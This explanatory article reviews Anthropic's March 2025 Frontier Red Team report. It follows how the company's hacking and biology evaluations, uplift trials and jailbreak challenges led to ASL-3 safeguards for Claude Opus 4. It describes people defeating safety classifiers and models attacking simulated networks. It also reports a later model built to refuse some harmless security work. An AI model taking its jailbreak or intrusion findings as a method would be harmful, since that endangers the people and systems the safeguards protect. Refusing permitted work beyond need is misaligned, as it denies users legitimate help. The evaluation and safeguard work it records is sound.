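# Anthropic's March 2025 Frontier Red Team report and its forecast that stronger safeguards would soon be needed

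## What did the March 2025 report predict?

*Progress from our Frontier Red Team* is a short report on how far Anthropic's Claude language models could help people with hacking and with biological weapons. Anthropic, an AI developer, posted it on 19 March 2025. It covers a year of testing across four model releases, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before. Anthropic saw "early warning" signs of rapid progress in skills that have both civilian and harmful uses. It judged that its models did not yet substantially raise the risk to national security, but that they were approaching a threshold at which its own policy would require stronger safeguards. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards as a precaution.

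Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what it can be made to do. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does this to test for capabilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in hacking, biology and autonomous operation. Logan Graham has led the team since November 2022 and, according to the CV that Graham (2025) filed with Congress, built a staff of 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. The team is part of Anthropic's policy organisation, which is unusual for a testing group. Graham told Fortune (2025) that no other team, as far as Graham knew, had the explicit task of finding such risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". In the same profile, security and defence experts said the work also helps Anthropic's business, particularly in Washington.

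Anthropic had made a similar forecast in 2023. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) described more than 150 hours of work in which biosecurity experts probed one of the company's models. It concluded that, without countermeasures, the biological risks might materialise within two to three years, that is, between July 2025 and July 2026. The March 2025 forecast gives no such dates, and what it commits Anthropic to depends on the policy behind it.

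### The policy and its burden of proof

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), or RSP, is a voluntary commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The version in force in March 2025 dated from October 2024. Because the policy is voluntary, the company can rewrite it. Anthropic made small revisions on 31 March and 14 May 2025 and replaced the whole text in February 2026. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) reported that the replacement softened the central commitment on the grounds that rivals had no such constraints.

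The RSP sorts safeguards into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each tier includes deployment safeguards against misuse by customers and other users, and security safeguards against theft of the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without safeguards. In March 2025 every Anthropic model operated under the baseline, ASL-2, which meant a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse, and security good enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. At the next tier, ASL-3, deployment safeguards must withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Security safeguards must protect the weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies, but need not stop a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic.

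A model moves from one tier to the next when it reaches a capability threshold. The relevant threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Anthropic later labelled it CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The baseline is what those people could have done with the online resources of 2023, funding and up to a year. Anthropic conceded in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a more detailed list of worrying capabilities, which it treats as sensitive. Anthropic used the same wording for the definition in May 2025 as in the October 2024 version.

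The later outcome depended on a rule that Anthropic can leave a model at ASL-2 only if it makes a positive case that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. To do this, the company must map the likely ways of causing harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without safety training. If the case fails, Anthropic's policy is to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". ASL-3 is therefore required if the model has reached the threshold or if Anthropic cannot show that it is well below it.

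The second situation is much easier to reach. Anthropic said in a footnote that there might be a substantial period when a model was not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company could not rule out the danger to its own satisfaction. This happens as models get stronger, and also when tests become so easy that they no longer distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. By February 2025, one benchmark of laboratory biology skills had already become too easy, and Anthropic stopped accepting it as a valid way to rule out the threshold.

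That admission comes from Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which the company published with the model on 24 February 2025 to report its tests and safety decisions. The card also describes how Anthropic applied the rule. The Frontier Red Team tested six successive versions of the model and wrote up the results, and a separate internal team criticised the write-up. The two teams went through more rounds of argument than usual because the first results showed "complex patterns". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, settled on ASL-2. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025) reports that in mid-February, days before the release, senior members of the safety team messaged Amodei with the concern that the model could help someone create bioweapons without the right safeguards.

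### Two wordings of one forecast

In the system card, Anthropic called Claude 3.7 Sonnet "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. But based on its recent CBRN testing, the company saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards", a sentence that appears twice in the document.

The report of 19 March came 23 days later and is vaguer. Anthropic wrote that, based "in part" on its biology research, it believed its models were "getting closer to crossing the capabilities threshold that requires AI Safety Level 3 safeguards", and that this was prompting it to invest more so that the measures would be ready in time. The March statement doesn't specify a model or an event, as the February sentence does, and neither gives a date or a number. In the February sentence, "substantial" could mean 20% or 70%, and "may require" adds a second hedge.

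On 6 March, between the dates of the other two documents, Anthropic gave a third account in a submission to the White House on the government's planned AI strategy. In it, Anthropic (2025) described "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. The tone is stronger than in either of the other documents. The submission also had a different purpose, as Anthropic was asking the administration to preserve and build up federal testing of AI models.

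Some imprecision was perhaps unavoidable. The RSP called for informal forecasts at each full round of testing, including an estimate of how the model would do on the same tasks next time, and Anthropic acknowledged that these were open research questions. Anthropic's later accounts made the forecast less precise still. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), it recalled having noted that "future models would soon be near or cross the threshold". The accompanying announcement described a "very real possibility" that "near future models" might warrant the measures. The February wording is a better basis for judging the forecast, because both later accounts left out the phrase "our next model".

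Both original statements rest on biology. The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and left nuclear and radiological testing to the US government, so the "recent CBRN testing" that persuaded the company was in effect biological testing. It consisted of automated exams, expert red teaming, and small trials of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without one. The RSP had one other threshold that could trigger ASL-3 protections, at least for security. It applied to models able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not near it. The model solved 23% of a set of hard software problems, and Anthropic had set the warning mark at 50%.

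The March report gives hacking as much space as biology, and the gains in hacking were striking, but the ASL-3 forecast does not depend on them. The RSP listed cyber operations as a capability to keep under assessment but set no formal threshold for it, so better hacking would not automatically trigger new safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic said it was uncertain whether the risk from AI-assisted hacking reached a catastrophic level. The report's prediction about hacking is looser than its ASL-3 forecast. As models get better at extended thinking, in which they reason at length before answering, it expects them to do better at hacking tasks "out of the box", and some of the special software that researchers had built to help them may become obsolete.

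### Why publish a warning

Anthropic gave a commercial reason for the Frontier Red Team's work as well as a protective one, writing that it "helps us move faster, not slower". A company that sets its thresholds and plans its tests in advance doesn't have to work out what counts as dangerous in the week of a launch, and a warning that comes one model early leaves time to build the safeguards. Without that preparation, a company can end up in a scramble like the one in mid-February. The argument also raises an obvious worry, because the people giving the warnings work for a company that wants to keep releasing models. Anthropic addressed this partly by bringing governments into the testing.

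The US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, under voluntary agreements. Anthropic shared its capabilities report with both institutes and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and drew on the institutes' analysis in choosing ASL-2. It is unclear how much the institutes confirmed, because Anthropic told the White House that the exercises with them had "validated" its findings on biological weapons, but said in the system card only that their testing "contributed to our understanding". In a disclosure form for a congressional hearing in December 2025, Graham (2025) still listed a voluntary agreement for pre-deployment testing with the US institute, by then called CAISI.

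Nuclear risks required a different kind of testing because the information a tester would have to check is secret. Since February 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear arsenal, has evaluated Claude for nuclear and radiological knowledge. Government staff do the red teaming in a classified environment, using methods adapted from Anthropic's work on other CBRN risks, and share only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic called the partnership the first of its kind and a model for other sensitive fields. The evaluations give Anthropic a check on its own judgment, but the public cannot use them for that purpose because the company does not publish the results.

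### Three claims to check

Taken together, the February and March statements contain three claims that later events could bear out or embarrass.

One claim was that capability was nearing the threshold. Flat biology test results in the next model would have counted against it, as would evidence that higher scores did not help real novices. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a written exercise carries over to the real world, and how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge. But the claim was hard to prove wrong, because any improvement brings a model "closer" to the threshold. Outsiders cannot measure the remaining distance, since Anthropic withholds some of its CBRN results and the cutoff scores it sets for them.

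The report made a riskier prediction when it said the next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. This forecast would have looked poor if Anthropic had tested its next leading model, shown it to be sufficiently far below the threshold and released it under ASL-2. Even that would not have refuted the forecast, because something with a "substantial probability" of happening may still not happen. A correct forecast would be nearly as hard to interpret, since the model could need the safeguards for two very different reasons: it had become dangerous, or the tests could no longer prove it safe. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic also decided to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary. Their presence on Claude Opus 4 therefore cannot confirm the forecast, and the evidence has to come from the test results.

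The last claim was that the safeguards would be ready in time. Anthropic stated this as an intention, but it is the easiest of the three claims to disprove. It would have counted against the claim if Anthropic had delayed a launch to finish the protections, released a model without protections that the RSP required, or used the stopgaps that the policy allowed, such as switching users to a weaker model for one subject. Anthropic had already published outline plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, and early in 2025 it described Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. But Anthropic also writes the standard it has to meet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, it amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The earlier text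 had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

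## What did the report find about hacking, and did its warning hold up?

Anthropic called 2024 a "zero to one" moment for AI and hacking, meaning that AI went from almost no ability to some. Its main evidence came from capture-the-flag exercises (CTFs), in which a contestant finds and exploits a planted software weakness to retrieve a hidden string. Anthropic estimated that Claude went from a high-school student's level to an undergraduate's in these exercises in one year.

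The estimate drew on two public sets of challenges. Intercode CTF consists of problems written for high-school competitions. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of them to solving nearly all. The harder set, Cybench, has 40 challenges from four competitions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of them within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's leading model a year earlier. Solutions to public challenges often circulate online, so a model may have memorised them in training. Anthropic therefore had new challenges written, and the results convinced it that the improvement was real. It reported no scores from human students, though, so "undergraduate" is best read as a loose comparison.

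### One year or one model

The detailed results that Anthropic had published in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card look less dramatic. Anthropic and its outside partners graded the tasks by difficulty, with easy ones expected to take a person less than three hours and medium ones three to five. The model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, while its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), had solved 11 and 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four reverse-engineering tasks, which involve working out what a program does without its source code, and all four tasks that required it to work through a network unaided. Anthropic didn't run the hardest tasks because the model had not done well across the medium ones.

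On Cybench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of 34 challenges at least once. Its predecessor had solved 14.

The two accounts differ partly because they use different baselines. The yearly comparison spans several releases, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) was only four months older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Much of the year's gain had already happened by the time Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) was released.

Counting the challenges a model solves at least once can also hide gains in reliability when the model gets many tries. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on any one try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* rises from 10% to 30%, the chance of success over five tries doubles, from 41% to 83%, but over thirty tries it rises only from 96% to almost 100%. Anthropic did see some gains in reliability on one group of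 tasks, where the new model was more consistent at challenges that Claude had solved before.

Although the yearly figures are more useful for judging the trend, the system card gives a better picture of the model's hacking ability in February 2025, which was limited. One group of custom challenges tested whether the model could break into software on a remote server. Anthropic considered near-perfect scores on the easy and medium challenges a minimum for giving meaningful help in real operations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5 of the 11 easy challenges and neither of the medium ones.

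### Simulated networks and an expert-built toolkit

Most CTFs test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion can involve dozens of machines and a long chain of steps. Anthropic and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested models on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. One imitated the 2017 mass theft of personal data from Equifax, a credit-reporting agency. To succeed, a model had to extract specific data from the network.

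The models failed on their own but did much better with Incalmo, a toolkit the researchers had built. With Incalmo, a model plans the broad steps and specialised programs written by experts carry them out, so the model doesn't have to get every technical detail right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had five tries at each of three networks and extracted all the target data at least once in two of them. In a fuller account covering six models and ten networks, Anthropic reported that models with the toolkit fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four. Without it, one model got a single file out of one network.

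Much of the success in these results came from the toolkit. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) later extended the work to 40 networks and counted an attempt as successful if it reached at least one valuable target. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 networks with the toolkit, but in only 3 with the best alternative set-up. Model size mattered less, and even the small Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in most networks. A better toolkit could therefore raise the risk from existing models.

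The tests were limited evidence about real attacks because nobody was defending the networks, the attacks used known weaknesses, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Anthropic called the results a "foreshadowing" of the role that models might soon play in both attack and defence. It also predicted that, as models got better at extended thinking, some of what a toolkit like Incalmo provides "may become obsolete".

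### When models stopped needing the toolkit

The first sign came two months later, when Claude Opus 4 solved two of four network challenges without help. Anthropic noted that no Claude model had solved one unaided before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved none of four, but the comparison is rough because the mix of easy and medium challenges had changed. Opus 4 also solved 22 of 39 Cybench challenges. On the larger Carnegie Mellon networks, Anthropic still gave Opus 4 the toolkit. The 3-in-40 result for Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, suggests that models of that generation still needed it.

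Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a direct test that followed in September 2025. The company removed the toolkit, leaving the model with a command line and standard security software. No Claude model obtained anything of value on five of the nine networks. On the other four, at least one model succeeded, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost every measure. It also made progress on a 30-machine network where all of them had failed. However, it was not reliable, succeeding in two of five tries on the Equifax simulation.

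Anthropic saw the five failures as evidence of a "critical gap" in the model's ability to run an operation mostly on its own. But it also concluded that specialised toolkits are needed less as the underlying model improves, which is close to the wording of the March prediction. Bruce Schneier (2026), a prominent security expert with no stake in Anthropic's forecast, said of these results in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* that progress was faster than he had expected.

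Stronger evidence came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Again, the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

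The toolkit prediction therefore came true in part by September 2025, six months after Anthropic made it, and in substance by April 2026. The April result is not a strict retest, because the institute used its own network rather than Carnegie Mellon's networks. But a model that can sometimes carry out a 32-step attack by itself has little need for software that breaks the job into simple commands.

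It is less clear that this happened for the reason Anthropic gave, which was extended thinking. By autumn 2025, Anthropic was deliberately emphasising security skills in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it believed hacking had reached an "inflection point" and wanted defenders to benefit from AI first. That training gave Anthropic some control over whether its forecast came true.

Computing power also affected performance. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study on the AI Security Institute's site, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model could use during a test added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. A model that fails with little computing power may succeed with more, so some of the apparent gap between early and late models could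 reflect how much computing power their testers allowed.

### Evidence from people and real attacks

None of these tests measured how much a model helps a person, which matters for a warning about misuse. RAND, a policy research organisation, offers some evidence in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Novices failed at a set of CTF challenges even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. People without any security expertise can now solve all of them in less than an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that unskilled people will very soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already.

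Skilled people were still ahead of Claude at hacking in 2025. Anthropic entered it in security competitions designed mainly for humans, where it often finished in the top quarter but trailed the best teams on the hardest challenges. Real attackers also found that it needed supervision. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from Irregular, a security firm that builds tests with Anthropic, discusses an attack campaign known as GTG-1002. AI did much of the work in that campaign, but its output was sometimes wrong and included vulnerabilities that did not exist. Irregular concluded that models gave useful help but could not yet run a campaign alone.

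### A warning with no threshold behind it

The RSP still set no threshold for hacking at any ASL when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these gains did not trigger any formal safeguards. Anthropic did use the ASL labels informally. For Opus 4, "ASL-3" hacking ability meant being able to substantially help unsophisticated attackers or expand the operations of elite ones. Anthropic judged that its models' hacking abilities did not pose a catastrophic risk, but it had not committed to what result would change that judgment.

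This mattered more as the tests became too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than 80% of the Cybench challenges it attempted when it had 30 tries at each. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100%, also with 30 tries at each, and reached the ceiling of every hacking test Anthropic was using. The company said it could no longer use those benchmarks to track progress. Two months later Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it attempted, on every try.

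When Anthropic ran out of useful hacking tests, it promised only harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse, although running out of useful tests in biology can oblige it to apply stronger safeguards.

### Restricting Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos Preview, because the model could find previously unknown flaws in real software with little human guidance and often turn them into working attacks. It limited access to vetted partners, who would use the model to secure their own systems through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Decoder put the number at about 50 companies. It also reported that critics thought the restriction overblown and suspected a marketing exercise or a shortage of computing capacity, though it called this speculation.

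Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the dispute using public evidence. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well. Epoch AI attributed this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks that were too easy to separate the two models. It also noted that the released version had completed an industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, after the model had failed it in the AI Security Institute's first evaluation.

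Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. It is harder to tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities on record at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Even so, Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype and wide access would force organisations to patch their software much faster.

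In June 2026 Anthropic found a way to release a model of this kind to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two versions with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that look for hacking requests. When they detect one in Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Anthropic judged these safeguards extremely difficult to break, "though not impossible".

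The safeguards also restrict legitimate users. Anthropic later explained that Fable 5 blocks work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing malware. For now, Anthropic also aims to block much of what professional security testers do, because whether something is a test or an attack often depends on who authorised it, and the company does not yet have good enough controls to limit access to people it can trust. It wants to allow ordinary defensive work, but it set a wider safety margin than for earlier models and accepts that Fable 5 will refuse some harmless requests.

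## How did the biology findings lead to ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4?

Unlike hacking, biology had a formal threshold in the RSP, and Anthropic had to show that each new model was well below it. Most of Anthropic's biology tests were rule-out evaluations. A low score on one shows that a model is safely below the threshold, but a high score is inconclusive. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold takes a rule-in evaluation, which Anthropic described as much harder to run because it usually involves a trial with people.

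In May 2025 Anthropic gave two new models, Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, most of the tests it had given Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | about 2.1×, later re-marked as 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× | 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk |
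| Long virology tasks | 69.7% (one test, scored differently) | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% | below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% rules it in |
| Virology Capabilities Test | above the expert average | above the expert average, below 3.7 | slightly above 3.7 | expert average of 22.1% |
| LAB-Bench (four parts) | slightly above its predecessor | nearing human level | human level or better on three parts | human level on all four parts |
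| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 or 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

Opus 4 made its clearest gains on long tasks. The exam-style tests gave mixed results or had become too easy to be informative.

### The planning trial

In the test closest to the threshold's wording, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans using a detailed rubric. The test did not include laboratory work.

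Anthropic ran the trial for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outside participants and its own employees. The outside participants averaged 50% with the model and 24% without it, while the employees averaged 57% and 27%. Both assisted groups averaged well below the 80% that the company had set in advance as a sign of ASL-3 ability. One employee scored 91%, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

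In the next round, people using Opus 4 averaged 63%, those using Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the control group averaged 25%. Every participant again made critical errors.

Uplift is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. For Opus 4 that is 63 ÷ 25, or about 2.5. Anthropic gives 2.53, presumably from unrounded averages. Its analysis of the threat had suggested that uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out ASL-3.

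That caution was reasonable, because a slightly lower control group average would have put Opus 4's uplift above 2.8. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, uplift would have been 63 ÷ 22, or 2.86. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, and Anthropic reported the control average as 25% ± 13%. If the 13 points are the standard deviation among participants, the average for a group of nine is uncertain by about 4 points (13 ÷ √9). A 3-point shift in either direction could easily happen by chance, so the trial could not establish whether the true uplift was above or below 2.8.

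The upper limit could not have been reached in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic also listed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative sign of significant risk. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, it could not have been reached either. If it means an average score of 80%, as in the earlier trial, Opus 4's users fell 17 points short.

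Both limits came from an analysis of real-world uplift. Anthropic considered written trials much weaker evidence, and said it was being conservative by applying similar limits to them.

The results also depended on the marking scheme, which Deloitte updated between the two rounds. Under the new scheme, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift fell from about 2.1 to 1.53, which makes the improvement from 3.7 to Opus 4 look larger than the originally published figures would suggest. The lower limit stayed at 2.8 despite the change. If the old scheme had raised Opus 4's uplift in the same proportion as 3.7's, the result would have been about 3.5, well over that limit, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether this would have happened.

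The case for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was stronger. Its uplift of 1.70 was well below 2.8 and not much above the re-marked figure for Sonnet 3.7. But Anthropic had tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the one it released.

### Virology tasks and expert judgment

The long virology tasks test whether a model with access to software tools can carry out a complex process from beginning to end. A score between 50% and 80% is inconclusive and means more testing is needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7%, within that range.

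The 70% score from February and the 83% score from May are not comparable. In February, Anthropic used a single test with 13 parts and what it called the most conservative approach to scoring. In May, it used two tests and based the scores on five tries at each. Sonnet 4's results confirm that the scale had changed. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4 outperformed Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both tests, yet its scores of 55% and 63.5% were below the February score of 69.7%. It is safer to compare the three models within the May round, where Opus 4 came first on both tests. The gains came mainly from the design part of the work rather than from laboratory protocols.

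Opus 4's 83% was also above the 80% mark for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic wrote that the model's performance on the two tests increased its concern, and that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in mark. It did not discuss Opus 4 passing that mark on one test. The other score, 72%, was in the inconclusive range, and a model's best result in five tries is weak evidence of how a novice would fare. Still, the 83% is the only published biology result on which Opus 4 exceeded a rule-in mark.

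The exams were less useful for judging Opus 4's risk. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks about virology problems using text and images, and gives credit only for selecting all the correct answers and no wrong ones. Experts average 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten them, so Opus 4's slightly higher score was not enough to rule out danger or to establish that the model posed a new one.

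In February, Anthropic had stopped accepting LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of questions about laboratory biology. Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on three of its four parts but remained far below it at interpreting figures, so it did not meet the formal threshold.

Opus 4 outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, which was no improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reported a score of 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that model's system card and 18 in the Opus 4 system card, and did not explain the difference. People marked the answers by hand, and Anthropic considered the scores unreliable. Still, the result is some evidence that Opus 4 was not better at everything. In another test, models tried to get harmful orders past the screening used by DNA suppliers, and none completed the whole task.

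Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days, looking for dangerous help and for mistakes that would stop an attacker. They had earlier found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not warrant ASL-3 protections. They saw substantially increased risk with Opus 4 in certain parts of the process, although the model still made errors that would have defeated many would-be attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. This is expert opinion with no fixed pass mark, so outsiders cannot check it as they can check a ratio, but it is consistent with the results of the planning trial and the virology tasks.

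### The decision of 22 May 2025

Anthropic followed the same decision process as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using the highest score that any tested version of each model achieved. On 22 May it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold but could not rule this out. It called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". In the announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

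The company also had to rule out ASL-4, the next tier up, whose biological threshold concerned help to state programmes with moderate resources. On this measure, Opus 4 seemed similar to its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It averaged 0.45 on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 0.41 for the earlier model. An expert who tested its help with designing new threats found no overall improvement.

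The test results were only part of the reason for ASL-3. Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model regardless of the results. It wanted the protections working before a model might require them, and it expected to need practice refining them.

By the time Opus 4 launched on 22 May, the RSP required ASL-3 safeguards because Anthropic had not shown that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic presented the safeguards as a precautionary choice, which the RSP permits when a company is not sure a model needs the higher standard. That is a fair description of its early decision to prepare them.

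Anthropic therefore had a good deal of control over whether its forecast came true. It decided in advance to apply ASL-3 to its most advanced model, and it judged for itself how close a model could come to a limit before it needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic was still willing to clear a model when it thought the results allowed it, as it did with Sonnet 4. But the advance decision did not cover Sonnet 4, so that case cannot show what Anthropic would have done if Opus 4 had scored lower.

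### How the safeguards worked

Anthropic expected a novice trying to build a weapon to need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. It did not try to keep Opus 4 from sharing every isolated fact that is already easy to find.

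Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations in real time, were the main defence. To build them, Anthropic wrote down which uses of its models were prohibited, sensitive but possibly legitimate, or clearly harmless. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained the classifiers on them to tell harmful exchanges from permitted ones. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

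Other measures dealt with attacks that got through. Slower, more accurate classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards, and outside firms watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. A bug bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. When Anthropic learned of a jailbreak, it could generate many variations and train the classifiers to recognise them. Anthropic also let vetted organisations with a legitimate need bypass some of the blocking.

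Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) presents the company's case that these measures were good enough. In a public challenge against an earlier system, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions. Only four got past them on all eight, after an average of 50 hours' work. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat because they were smaller and designed to block fewer harmless requests. But the system prepared for release blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had succeeded against an early version, while the earlier system blocked 93.1%.

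Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 requirement to withstand persistent misuse as a requirement to place significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10–20% of days, or up to 73 days a year. Anthropic thought this frequency overstated the remaining risk, because most jailbreaks also make the model's answers worse.

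Classifiers don't help once someone has stolen the model weights, so Anthropic also introduced more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission then expires. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a low enough limit would slow a theft and give the company time to notice it.

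The data limits were still preliminary when Opus 4 launched. Anthropic expected undetected theft to become very difficult only "over time". Security staff made up 5.2% of its workforce, just inside the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard.

### What happened to ASL-3 afterwards

Anthropic appears never to have settled whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. In its Transparency Hub entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic (2026) said it still had not determined whether Opus 4, Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5 had passed the threshold. It has since retired Opus 4.

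ASL-3 began as a provisional measure for Opus 4 but became normal practice. Anthropic applied it to Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in 2025, and to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released under ASL-2 in October 2025. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 because Haiku 4.5 mostly scored below Sonnet 4.

Anthropic soon faced the same difficulty in proving a model safe one tier higher. It concluded that Opus 4.5 had not reached the ASL-4 threshold, but experts in a trial scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors with the model than with its predecessors. The company warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible" with its existing methods.

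Anthropic changed how it classified models after it rewrote the RSP in February 2026. It first assessed a model under the new version in April, with Claude Mythos Preview. Model summaries now refer to a threshold called CB-1, which closely resembles the old CBRN-3 but covers only known chemical and biological weapons. A higher threshold, CB-2, covers help for expert-backed teams seeking weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

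The term "ASL-3" is now used mainly as the name of a set of protections. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic promised to keep protections for the relevant models at least as rigorous as the existing ones. It would not guarantee how effective they would be against future attackers, because attackers adapt.

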